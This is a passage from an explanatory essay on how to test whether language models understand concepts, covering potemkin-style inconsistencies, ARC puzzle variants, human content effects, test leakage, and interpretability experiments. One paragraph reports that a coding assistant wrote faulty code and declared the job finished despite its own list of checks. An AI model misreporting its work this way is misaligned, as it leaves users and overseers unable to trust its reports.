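| Generate an example | Invent a game in which a given player has a strictly dominant strategy | 0.40 |
| Edit an example | Complete a haiku that has a piece missing | 0.40 |

The classification rate is the error rate doubled, so that guessing, which would get half of these questions right, scores 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means the models got a little over a quarter of the questions wrong.

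The models' answers were also sometimes inconsistent. Each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, judged what it had written. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is no better than chance, the scores ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to 0.64 for GPT-4o. If a model had a consistent but mistaken idea of a concept, its judgements should still have matched its own examples.

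*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, so a definition isn't a keystone even for people. It also objects to the doubling and the lack of any measurement of how often people would fail. The post goes too far when it halves the figures for all three tasks, since Mancoridis and colleagues describe scaling only the classification figures. On that description, the models failed 40% of the generation and editing questions.

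Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated the objection about definitions. In a further analysis, they also required some correct classifications before crediting a model with the keystone, and this only modestly improved performance on later questions. Their answer about people is weaker, because they give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but didn't test anyone. The post's author guesses that people would fail less often than the models did, which seems likely.

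*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) points out that people who can do a task can usually also explain it, predict what will happen, spot errors and reason about alternatives. It argues that these abilities are less well integrated in language models. If so, a model's good definition of a concept is weaker evidence that it can apply the concept than the same definition from a student. The definition may still show that the model understands something narrower.

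Another problem with the formal argument is that it treats a single mistake as a misunderstanding, because an interpretation counts as correct only if it equals f\* for every possible example. By this standard, a poet who miscounts the syllables of one long word does not understand haikus. Mancoridis and colleagues also had models write questions, answer them and grade the answers, and reported a rate of 0.62 as a lower bound on potemkins. They reason that a model that rejects a correct answer has misunderstood the concept, because a judge who understood it would have accepted the answer. But a teacher who understands fractions can still mismark one when tired. Some of the 0.62 may come from slips of this kind, so it is not a secure lower bound on misunderstanding.

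### One rule, five uses

The models in that experiment are old, but Beger, Yi and Mitchell's *PotARCin* (2026) found similar gaps in newer ones. It used 400 puzzles from ARC. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Five models were asked to solve the puzzles and also to write the rule as a program, judge whether five new pairs followed it, invent a pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from a finished grid.

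GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84% to 89% of the puzzles in the ordinary way, while MiniMax M2.5 solved 73% and Kimi K2.5 solved 63%. But the five models completed all five other tasks for only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. Kimi K2.5's share was nearly twice MiniMax M2.5's, although it had solved fewer puzzles in the ordinary way.

Part of the drop occurs because a model has more chances to fail across five tasks than on one. A model that got each task right 90% of the time, independently, would complete all five 0.9^5, or 59%, of the time. Beger and colleagues therefore compared five different tasks with five attempts at one task, using 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already passed. At least one failure occurred in 25.5% of trials with different tasks and 20.2% with repetition, so repetition alone would have revealed most of the failures. Without the task of inventing a pair,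 the rates were almost the same (15.0% and 14.4%).

They also report that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model's program was correct but its answer to another task was wrong, the program agreed with the answer 21% of the time. Low agreement is to be expected here, because a correct rule should never agree with a wrong answer. But the result does show that the models could write down the right rule and still misapply it, as people do with rules of grammar, so they weren't simply following one mistaken rule throughout.

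### People's answers change too

Requiring complete robustness would set a standard that people do not meet. Many people accept the argument "all flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" because its conclusion is true. The same faulty logic is much easier to see in "all insects need oxygen, mice need oxygen, so mice are insects". Psychologists call this difference a *content effect*.

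Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) compared people and language models on the same kinds of logic problem in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*. One task was to judge whether arguments were valid. Both groups were more accurate when the logical answer agreed with ordinary knowledge.

Another was the Wason selection task, in which people have to choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. Suppose the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other, and the cards show A, K, 4 and 7. The right choice is A and 7, but most people get this wrong. They do much better when the rule is that beer drinkers must be adults and the cards show people's drinks and ages. On this task, people did much worse than the larger models in Lampinen's experiment and made different mistakes.

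If understanding required correct answers whatever the content, few people would understand logic, arithmetic or other people's beliefs, since people make mistakes about all three. It is more reasonable to reject that requirement.

### Three weaker requirements

One alternative is to require robustness only over a stated range of changes. A driving examiner tests roundabouts and parking but doesn't fail people who can't race on ice. The choice of range can matter a lot. One ARC puzzle uses grids three cells wide, with one grey cell in each row, and the position of the grey cell determines the row's new colour. Another research group wrote a program to generate extra examples for each puzzle. For this one, it produced grids of any width, divided into three regions. The rule behind these grids also fits the original examples, but people would have little reason to guess it from them.

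When Beger and colleagues tested the models' programs on these broader versions of the puzzles, accuracy fell to about 3%. They sensibly did not treat this as the main result. Reported alone, it would have looked like proof that the models understood almost nothing.

A tester has to decide which features of the wording and setting should affect the answer, and listing them already partly describes what a good internal model would represent. This complicates the distinction between ability-based and model-based accounts of understanding, and Chen and colleagues ask whether the two converge in practice.

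A system could instead meet the requirement by being *no worse than competent people*. This standard allows for content effects and exposes unfair questions, since people who understand the subject would fail those too. But testers have to give people the same questions, which neither Ullman nor Mancoridis and colleagues report doing. Beger and colleagues wrote 50 new puzzles and kept each one only if at least one of two or three co-workers could solve it, but they asked these co-workers only for the ordinary answer, not for the other five tasks. Comparing accuracy also doesn't settle whether a system understands if it makes fewer mistakes than people do but stranger ones.

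The remaining option is to treat understanding as a matter of degree. Chen and colleagues explain that on an ability-based account, deeper understanding means better or broader performance. On a model-based account, it might mean having principles that are more basic. A model that contains Newton's laws of motion is deeper than one that contains only Kepler's laws of planetary motion, because one can derive Kepler's laws from Newton's.

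Requiring a perfect record discards information about how often a model succeeds. Beger and colleagues took the 20 puzzles for which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tasks and tested it on ten new versions of each set of tasks. It passed 70% of the time on average, but passed all ten versions for only five of the 20 puzzles. A score that required perfect robustness would be 25%, and would treat a puzzle with one failed version the same as a puzzle with ten. The average is more informative, but reporting both is better still.

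A claim about understanding is more useful if it states both how well the model does and the range of cases tested. For example, "this model tracks characters' false beliefs in short written stories, and gets 90% of the stories right when we change who knows what" is easier to check than "this model has a theory of mind". We could then judge whether 90% is good by comparing it with people's scores on the same stories.

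### Why the range must come first

A tester who waits until the results are in to decide which variations count can reach any conclusion. If a model fails the clear-bag story, its defenders can say that transparent containers were never part of the test, and if it passes, its critics can find a harder story. Ullman compares testing language models to a punishment from Greek myth, because by the time someone has shown that one system lacks an ability, there is a newer system that someone claims has it.

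Ullman also argues that we could still doubt a future model that passed all his altered tests, because our judgments about minds rightly depend on what we know about how a system works. That is a fair point on a model-based account. But if a model without understanding is more likely to fail the test than a model with it, it is also less likely to pass, so a pass is at least some evidence that the model understands.

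Testers should therefore decide in advance which changes to make, how many cases of each to use and what the right answers are. They should also include cases in which likely shortcuts give a different answer from the intended rule. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) describes a puzzle in which Claude Sonnet 4 had to find the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude instead picked the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This shortcut worked for the examples and would have worked for the puzzle's other test grids, so exposing it would have taken a different kind of grid, such as one whose bottom shape filled most of its rectangle.

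### Leaked test items

A careful choice of range doesn't help if a model has already seen the questions. Suppose a model that tracks beliefs would answer a question about an altered story correctly 90% of the time, and a model that doesn't would do so 20% of the time. A correct answer then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5. If the story and its answer were in the training data, the model that doesn't track beliefs might be right 80% of the time, and the ratio would fall to about 1.1.

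Ullman chose not to publish a systematic way to generate alterations, because developers could train a model on its output and nobody would learn whether the model could reason about beliefs. He admitted that his own paper was "likely shooting future researchers in the foot". The same problem affects ARC. Beger and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 were trained on the public puzzles.

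On the 50 new puzzles, which no model could have seen, the five models completed all five tasks only 1% to 8% of the time. Earlier exposure to the public puzzles may explain part of the difference, but we can't tell how much, because the new puzzles were probably also harder. The researchers mostly used settings that limited how much the models reasoned before answering, and stronger models have since appeared. The new puzzles are now public, so future models may have seen them.

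A leak can also make a model look worse than it is. If a model has memorised the popcorn story, the familiar wording may trigger the familiar answer even when Sam can see into the bag. This failure would resemble the mistakes that the word "thinks" caused, and would be weaker evidence that the model can't track beliefs. A tester could check by making the same change to an unfamiliar story, such as one about a glass jar of buttons with "screws" on the lid. If the model gets that right, the familiar wording probably caused the earlier failure.

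It is best to publish the range but keep the questions secret, or to generate new ones for each test. If the range is large and the tester samples from it at random, the model can't have memorised every answer, for the same reason that nobody could store Block's list of conversations. The model might still have learnt a shortcut that works across the whole range, but that would count against it only on a model-based account.

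## Do tests designed for people work on machines built differently?

A set of questions can be secret, varied and fair, and still measure one thing in a person and another in a machine. Doctors sometimes test a patient's concentration by asking them to count down from 100 in sevens. The patient has to hold each number in mind, subtract seven and keep going, so someone who gets through 93, 86, 79, 72 and 65 is probably alert. A pocket calculator can produce the same numbers, but they aren't evidence that it is alert.

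We can draw a conclusion about the patient because people who get these numbers right nearly always do it by concentrating, although a few may have learnt the list by heart. Most tests designed for people depend on the *shared-mechanism premise*, which is that people who get the same score mostly get it in the same way. Testers seldom state this premise because it is usually true. A machine that works in another way may get the same score without the abilities that go with it in people, or may fail for a reason that would never make a person fail.

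### What the premise adds to a score

Mancoridis and colleagues point out that people used to draw narrower conclusions about machines. If a program classified X-rays well, people expected it to do well on similar X-rays, but nobody said it understood vision. Now, when a language model does well in a school exam, many people say it understands the subject, as they would say of a pupil.

Statistics alone support only the narrower kind of conclusion. A model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another random sample from the same source. A teacher who expects a pupil with the same score to be able to help a classmate or spot a mistake in the textbook is also relying on knowledge of what pupils are like.

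Mancoridis and colleagues used F_h for the set of ways in which people can interpret a concept, and they use F_l for the ways in which language models can. Questions designed to expose human misunderstandings are a valid test of language models, they show, if

F_l = F_h

This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. Suppose some models judged haikus by counting letters, which no person does. A test would still catch them if it included a poem with the right number of syllables and an unusual number of letters. So a test can work on machines that misunderstand things in strange ways, as long as its designer knows those ways. Teachers know how pupils go wrong because they have marked a lot of homework. Nobody has a comparable record for language models, and a new model may go wrong differently from the last one.

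Programs that play the board game Go, for example, have been better than any person for years. *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias* (Rushing, 2024) mentions later research which found that such programs had missed a fundamental feature of the game, and that opponents could beat them by exploiting this gap. A person who could defeat champions would not have a gap like that. The programs' victories were a poor guide to how the programs would do against an opponent who played in an unusual way.

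### French's seagulls

French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, made a related objection to testing machines by conversation. He imagines an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there can't agree on what flying is, so they copy Turing. They follow a real seagull on one radar screen and a supposed flying machine on another, and try any experiment they like. They will certify that the machine flies only if they can never tell which is which. A helicopter, a bat or an albatross would fail this test, because it tests for flying like a seagull, and perhaps only like a seagull from that island.

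French agrees with Turing that any machine that passed the Turing test would be intelligent. But he objects that the test is for "culturally-oriented human intelligence", so an extremely intelligent machine could fail it.

His judge would expose the machine with *subcognitive* questions, whose answers depend on associations that people don't know they have. For example, the judge would ask people to rate "Flugly" from 0 to 10 as a child's name for a teddy bear, and then as the surname of a glamorous film star. Most people would rate it higher for the bear, perhaps because it sounds like "snugly" and "cuddly", though nobody taught them this. French would also ask people to rate dry leaves as hiding places. Many people remember hiding in piles of leaves as children, but no dictionary mentions this use.

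French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*, has the judge put a long list of such questions to a random sample of people and record how their answers are distributed. She then asks both contestants the same questions and identifies as the human the one whose answers are statistically closer to the sample's. She can also ask about the body. If you press your palms together, fold down both middle fingers so that their knuckles touch, and try to part the other fingertips one pair at a time, the ring fingers won't separate. A machine without hands would need a detailed theory of human muscles to predict this.

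French accepted that many people would fail too, including people from other cultures and people with disabilities, and said that failing shows nothing about intelligence. But he was sure that no machine could pass without having lived a human life in something very like a human body.

This last claim now looks doubtful. Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, replied that a simple algorithm without a body could answer such questions. How well his program did is disputed, but language models have made his general point much more plausible, because they learn from an enormous amount of writing by people who have smelt bread and named teddy bears. Jones and Bergen's judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, which shows that a program can seem human to ordinary judges without ever having tasted or smelt anything. However, the experiment was not French's test,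 because the judges did not have ratings from a random sample of people, and a model might still fail that test.

If models can learn human associations from text, French's questions can no longer be used to detect human experience. A person's answer that fresh bread smells nicer than a wet towel is good evidence that the person has smelt both, but the same answer from a language model is evidence that people who had smelt both wrote about it. French's other conclusion still holds, because a machine that fails may still be intelligent, just as the helicopter flies even though it fails a test based on seagulls.

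### What "attention" means in a language model

The shared-mechanism premise also affects the distraction objection, because "attention" means something quite different in a language model. It is a calculation that controls how much each piece of text so far contributes to processing the current piece.

Take a model that has to continue "The keys to the cabinet". The calculation gives each piece of text a score, s, for its relevance at this point, and turns the scores into weights:

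weight of piece i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + e^(s_3) + …)

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. If "keys" scores 3, "cabinet" 1 and "to" 0, and we leave out "the" for simplicity, the weights are about 84%, 11% and 4%. The model then combines information from the pieces in these proportions, so the plural "keys" has the most influence and "are" becomes a likely next word. Training determines how the model scores the pieces. A large model repeats this process many times for every piece of text, with different scores each time and other calculations in between.

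The weights always add up to 100%, so irrelevant text can take weight away from what matters. A hundred extra pieces that each score 0 would reduce the weight on "keys" from 84% to 16%. If training had led the model to give "keys" a score of 8 instead, the same hundred pieces would take only about 3%, but a single extra word that also scored 8 would take half. These scores are invented, and a real model has many chances to correct a bad weighting, but the arithmetic suggests one reason why near-matches did more damage than random documents in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

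### How human attention differs

A person's attention is much more limited than that of a language model, which can weigh thousands of pieces of text at once. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a bottleneck in the brain that lets people attend to only one thing at a time. People who are busy with one task can fail to see somebody in a gorilla costume, or notice a second thing hundreds of milliseconds late. Estimates of working memory capacity are typically three or four items.

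Goals also guide human attention, even when a person isn't thinking about them. Wheeler's dinner guest breaks off a story when the smoke alarm sounds, although the guest had not been thinking about fire. According to *LLMs lack latent attention?* (Hicks, 2026), the philosopher Jelle Bruineberg calls the ability to keep such goals ready *latent attention*. Hicks used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, for three weeks and found it very good at spotting errors when he told it to look for them. Otherwise it would write faulty code and report that the job was finished, even when its own plan ended with a list of checks. He suggests that it has no reliable equivalent of latent attention.

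This is one person's experience with one product, and there are other explanations, such as training that rewarded the assistant for finishing. Someone could easily test this properly by putting an unmentioned problem into a few hundred tasks and counting how often the assistant reacted to it.

People's attention also lapses, as when their minds wander while they read. A language model that receives the same text twice does essentially the same calculation twice. GPT-5 chose "walk" in three of its ten answers about the car wash, probably because it picks each next piece of text partly at random, not because of a lapse in attention.

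### What this does to the objection

A language model can be distracted in the sense that irrelevant text can change its answer. But it seems more like a person misled by a confusing question than one who is bored or tired. So someone who wants to excuse a model's mistakes can't blame noise or nerves, and has to point to one of Millière and Rathkopf's auxiliary factors, such as an answer format that the model can't produce.

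The complaint about the man who said "yes, dear" doesn't transfer directly to machines either. A model's attention calculation runs for every answer, good or bad, so it is no use asking whether it was running when the model gave a good one. The man's reply was suspicious because it came from habit and bypassed abilities he could have used. The corresponding question about a model is whether its answer came from a routine association or from whatever it uses for more flexible reasoning.

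The inattentive judge objection is about the person asking the questions, so it applies regardless of how the machine works. But even a fully attentive judge can rely on the shared-mechanism premise without noticing, and reading the machine's answers more closely will not show whether the premise holds.

### Seeing a mind because the words are human

People are quick to read human states into what machines do. Some users of ELIZA became attached to it. Rushing quotes the psychologist Gary Marcus's example of a program that taught itself Breakout, a video game in which the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball. A popular video claimed that after 240 minutes the program "realizes" that the best technique is to dig a tunnel through the wall. Programs of this kind often did badly when researchers changed such games slightly. Marcus concluded that the program had no concept of a wall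 or a tunnel and had only learnt what to do in particular situations.

Fluent text makes this mistake even easier, because until recently nearly every sentence like "I was worried about you" came from someone who could worry. Some scientists have therefore argued that behaviour is no evidence at all of a general mental ability unless there is a theoretical reason to expect that ability in the machine. One such reason might be that the machine's words are connected to things in the world.

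The rule sounds cautious, but Rushing shows that it has an absurd consequence. Some invented numbers make this easier to see. Say that there is a 50% chance that a machine has this connection to the world, and that understanding is impossible without it. If the machine does have the connection, there is a 50% chance that it understands, and passing a test would raise this to 80%. Before the test, the overall chance that it understands is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. As long as we don't know whether the connection is there, the rule tells us to stay at 25% after a pass. But this requires that

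0.80 × P(connection | pass) = 0.25

which makes the probability of the connection about 31%. By passing, the machine has made it *less* likely that it has the connection, down from 50%, so failing would have to make it more likely. That is the wrong way round, because the connection was supposed to help a machine understand and therefore pass. Rushing finds similar trouble with a milder rule that treats behaviour as very weak evidence.

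### Dismissing a capacity because the method is strange

The opposite mistake, which Millière and Rathkopf call *mechanistic chauvinism*, is to take any substantial difference between a model's method and ours as evidence that its ability isn't general, even when it does at least as well as the average person. They think competence depends on whether the method is general and flexible. A model that had memorised a giant table of sums would not be competent at addition, while one with a general procedure could be, even if no person has ever added that way.

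They consider the objection that human thinking is the right standard because people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language, and models learn from text that people wrote. They accept this standard as a starting point, since researchers have to begin by looking for abilities they recognise, but the human version of an ability shouldn't become a requirement. If the definition of an ability included being made of brain cells, it would rule out every computer without any experiment.

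Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, criticise a cruder argument, that a language model can't understand anything because it is "just" a text predictor. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it is also worth a hundred dollars. Likewise, a model that predicts text might also understand it. To justify the "just", someone would have to show that prediction explains everything the model does and leaves no room for understanding, which is the question in dispute.

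Cappelen and Dever also call it a fallacy to treat poor performance as evidence that a system lacks mental abilities. They imagine aliens who decide that people have no minds because they can't remember everything that happened 742 days ago. But the aliens' judgement is unfair because of the test they chose, which many creatures with minds would fail.

So a strange method is no reason to deny an ability that a machine has shown over a suitable range of tasks. But it removes one of our usual reasons for expecting further abilities, so we have to check for those separately.

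### Asking a machine about its feelings

The shared-mechanism premise is especially doubtful when a machine reports its own experiences. The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed a test for consciousness, meaning having experiences such as pain, that relies entirely on conversation. As Bishop (2018) describes it in *Is Anyone Home?*, the tester might begin by asking whether the machine thinks of itself as anything more than its physical self, then move on to harder philosophical questions about consciousness. At the most demanding level, the tester would see whether the machine came up with an idea of consciousness on its own. Schneider and Turner hold that passing is sufficient evidence of consciousness, but that a conscious machine could still fail.

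They knew that a clever machine might repeat what it had learnt from people, so they would keep it off the internet and away from information about consciousness. Today's language models, by contrast, learn to write from text in which people constantly describe their feelings. A model trained on novels and diaries is likely to write convincingly about loneliness whether or not it can be lonely, so the likelihood ratio for such a passage is close to 1. A denial is little better as evidence, since developers can train a model to deny having feelings.

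Bishop doubts that anyone could list in advance everything the machine mustn't know. He also reports Schneider as saying that a tester could reuse the same questions. In that case, someone could store the answers of a machine that had passed in a trivial program, which would also pass. This program would be a version of Block's look-up machine small enough for anyone to build. Shieber's reply to Block doesn't help here, because it depends on the judge's questions being unpredictable. Asking new questions each time would deal with this objection, but not with the problem of what the machine has read.

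The test may also persuade hardly anyone, a difficulty that *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* calls the "audience problem". People who want such a test usually worry that a machine built the wrong way might not be conscious, however it behaves, so they should also doubt the result when a machine passes. Schneider herself, in *Which AI's Might be Conscious, and Why it Matters*, says language models like ChatGPT are not conscious, although she thinks some other existing systems might be.

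A language model's statements about its feelings are much weaker evidence than the same words from a person, though none of this rules out that some machines have experiences. The model's answers to arithmetic questions are better evidence of what it can do, because the tester can check them independently.

### How a small network adds

Researchers can sometimes find out how a machine gets its answers. The small networks that learnt clock addition are among the best-understood examples. Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the general method one of them had learnt. Their clock had 113 numbers, but the method is easier to follow on an ordinary clock with 12.

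In effect, the network treats each number as an angle. Each hour on a 12-hour clock is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60, and 60 degrees is 2 o'clock. The network works with the sines and cosines of the angles and multiplies them, following a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

For 9 and 5 this comes to 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5, or 0.5, which is the cosine of 60 degrees, the angle for two o'clock. Ten o'clock has the same cosine, but a matching rule for the sine distinguishes them. The network does this with several different sets of angles at once and outputs the number that fits them best.

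Hardly anyone would add 9 and 5 like this, but the method works for every pair of numbers. The network contains the kind of general procedure that understanding requires on a model-based account, yet it wouldn't count as able to add if adding had to mean counting on or carrying digits.

Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can detect a feature inside a network that contributes little or nothing to what the network does. Nanda and colleagues therefore tested whether their network uses these angles by removing parts of its activity. The network did much worse when they removed the parts that carried the angles, but not when they removed the rest.

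According to Millière and Rathkopf, even a fully trained network of this sort may contain a second procedure that only approximates the same sums.

Nanda and colleagues' network is small enough that a tester can learn everything about its ability from its answers. It works with 113 numbers, so there are 113 × 113, or 12,769, possible sums, and a computer can try them all. Looking inside the network explains how it adds, but isn't needed to show that it can. Nobody can try every question on a language model, so knowing its method would be far more useful, though the method is also far harder to find.

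### Changing a thought in a language model

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal states that a model could put into words if the occasion arose. They work at Anthropic and mainly studied one of its models, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A language model keeps a long list of numbers for each piece of text it processes, and its layers update this list one after another. Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change to the list at one layer would affect which words the model was likely to produce, either immediately or later. They averaged the results over a thousand samples of text, because a change that leads to the word "Spanish" in a single text might do so for some accidental reason. For each word in the model's vocabulary, this gave them a pattern of numbers that makes the model more likely to produce that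 word. They call the method the *Jacobian lens*, after the mathematical name for a table of such effects, and the states it picks out the *J-space*.

When Claude read a passage in Spanish, the pattern for "Spanish" was active even if nobody had asked about the language. Dehaene and colleagues describe what happened when researchers replaced it with the pattern for "French" and left the other patterns unchanged. Asked what language the passage was in, Claude answered "French". It gave "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" as the word for "hello", and "Franc" instead of "Peseta" as the currency before the euro. But when it only had to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish.

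Several answers changed together when the pattern changed, so the model must have been using the pattern to answer those questions. This is much stronger evidence than detecting the pattern would have been. The model evidently had another way of keeping track of the language, which was enough to write the next sentence.

The experiment also shows clearly how the shared-mechanism premise can fail. If someone writes good Spanish, we normally assume they know it's Spanish. The researchers interfered with Claude and produced one without the other. This shows that fluent writing and correct answers about the language depend on partly separate processes, so a tester who sees one shouldn't take the other for granted. It doesn't show that one occurs without the other in ordinary use.

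The result gives a way to test whether a model ever answers like the man in front of the television. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently, take in what it read and draw many routine inferences, but it struggled with more complicated internal reasoning. If a model still gives a good answer with its J-space suppressed, it probably produced that answer by routine. Knowing this would tell us more than the answer alone, but it wouldn't settle whether the model understood, since Mary and Arlene took in the meaning of dictated sentences without noticing how the sentences were connected.

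Claude also shows some sign of a limit like the one in people. While writing an unrelated sentence, it could work out 3² − 2 when told to, and the J-space contained first 9 and then 7. When it had to hold a concept in mind during an arithmetic task, its performance got moderately worse, as we might expect from the dual-task experiments on people. Dehaene and colleagues say that the J-space seems to hold around six coherent ideas in all, and that whether its limits are like ours is still unclear. So the contrast between a person's narrow attention and a model's broad attention applies to the attention calculation, but may not apply to everything the model does.

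### How far to trust these results

Gurnee and colleagues studied their own company's product. One of the outside commentators they invited, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on a model that anyone can download. Gurnee and colleagues admit that the lens is only approximate. It finds concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, so it misses many that need several, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

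Gurnee and colleagues borrow the term "global workspace" from a theory of consciousness that Dehaene and Naccache helped to develop, in which the brain makes selected information available to many processes at once. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel objects to this comparison in *Anthropic’s global workvibes theory*, arguing that they dropped most of the requirements for a workspace and kept those that naturally go with being able to report something. He may be right about the label, but that would not invalidate the experiment with Spanish and French. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has subjective experience, and this kind of experiment doesn't show that it does.

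Asking a model how it got its answer may not spare us all this work, because its explanation can be wrong. Dehaene and colleagues mention earlier research by the same group in which a model's account of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it had added them. People also invent explanations of their own behaviour, so this fault isn't unique to machines. But it weakens the idea that an explained answer stands in for many others, because a tester can't rely on an explanation to predict the model's other answers if the model used a different method from the one it described.

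### Why the answers still matter

Internal evidence can't replace behavioural evidence, because researchers need behaviour to find out what an internal state is about. The state is an unlabelled list of numbers, and Gurnee and colleagues named one pattern in it "Spanish" because it made the model more likely to output that word.

This left open what the pattern represented. It might only have made the model more likely to say "Spanish". In that case, exchanging it should have changed the answer about the name of the language but not the answers "Hola" and "Peseta". Those changed too, so the pattern must be connected to other things the model can say about the language and the countries where people speak it. The researchers could narrow this down by asking further questions, such as how the passage would sound aloud or what alphabet it uses. Similarly, we call the angles in the small network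 "numbers" only because the network's answers are correct if we read them that way.

An experiment of this kind is therefore still partly a behavioural test, because the researchers compare the model's answers before and after changing one thing inside it. The comparison shows which answers depend on that thing. Questions alone could not have shown this, however well chosen.

Examining the inner workings of large models may also make it harder to give a yes or no answer to whether they understand. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* argues that models are organised internally in ways that can support something like understanding, because this organisation unifies many separate facts or cases. But it also finds that, unlike people, models use many dissimilar mechanisms side by side. A model might answer one question about falling objects by applying a compact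 rule, and the next by recalling something it had memorised.

If so, a human exam could easily give the wrong impression of a model. When a pupil gets ten questions right, a teacher usually assumes that the pupil used the same knowledge to answer all ten. A model might use a different mix of mechanisms for each answer, and the eleventh question might depend on a weaker one. This could help explain why GPT-4o defined a rhyme scheme correctly and then failed to use it, though nobody has traced that failure to its cause.

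If researchers found that a single compact procedure produced a model's answers about falling objects, they would have good reason to expect correct answers for times nobody had tested. If they found several mechanisms, they could look for questions on which those mechanisms would give different answers and see which one the model's answers match.
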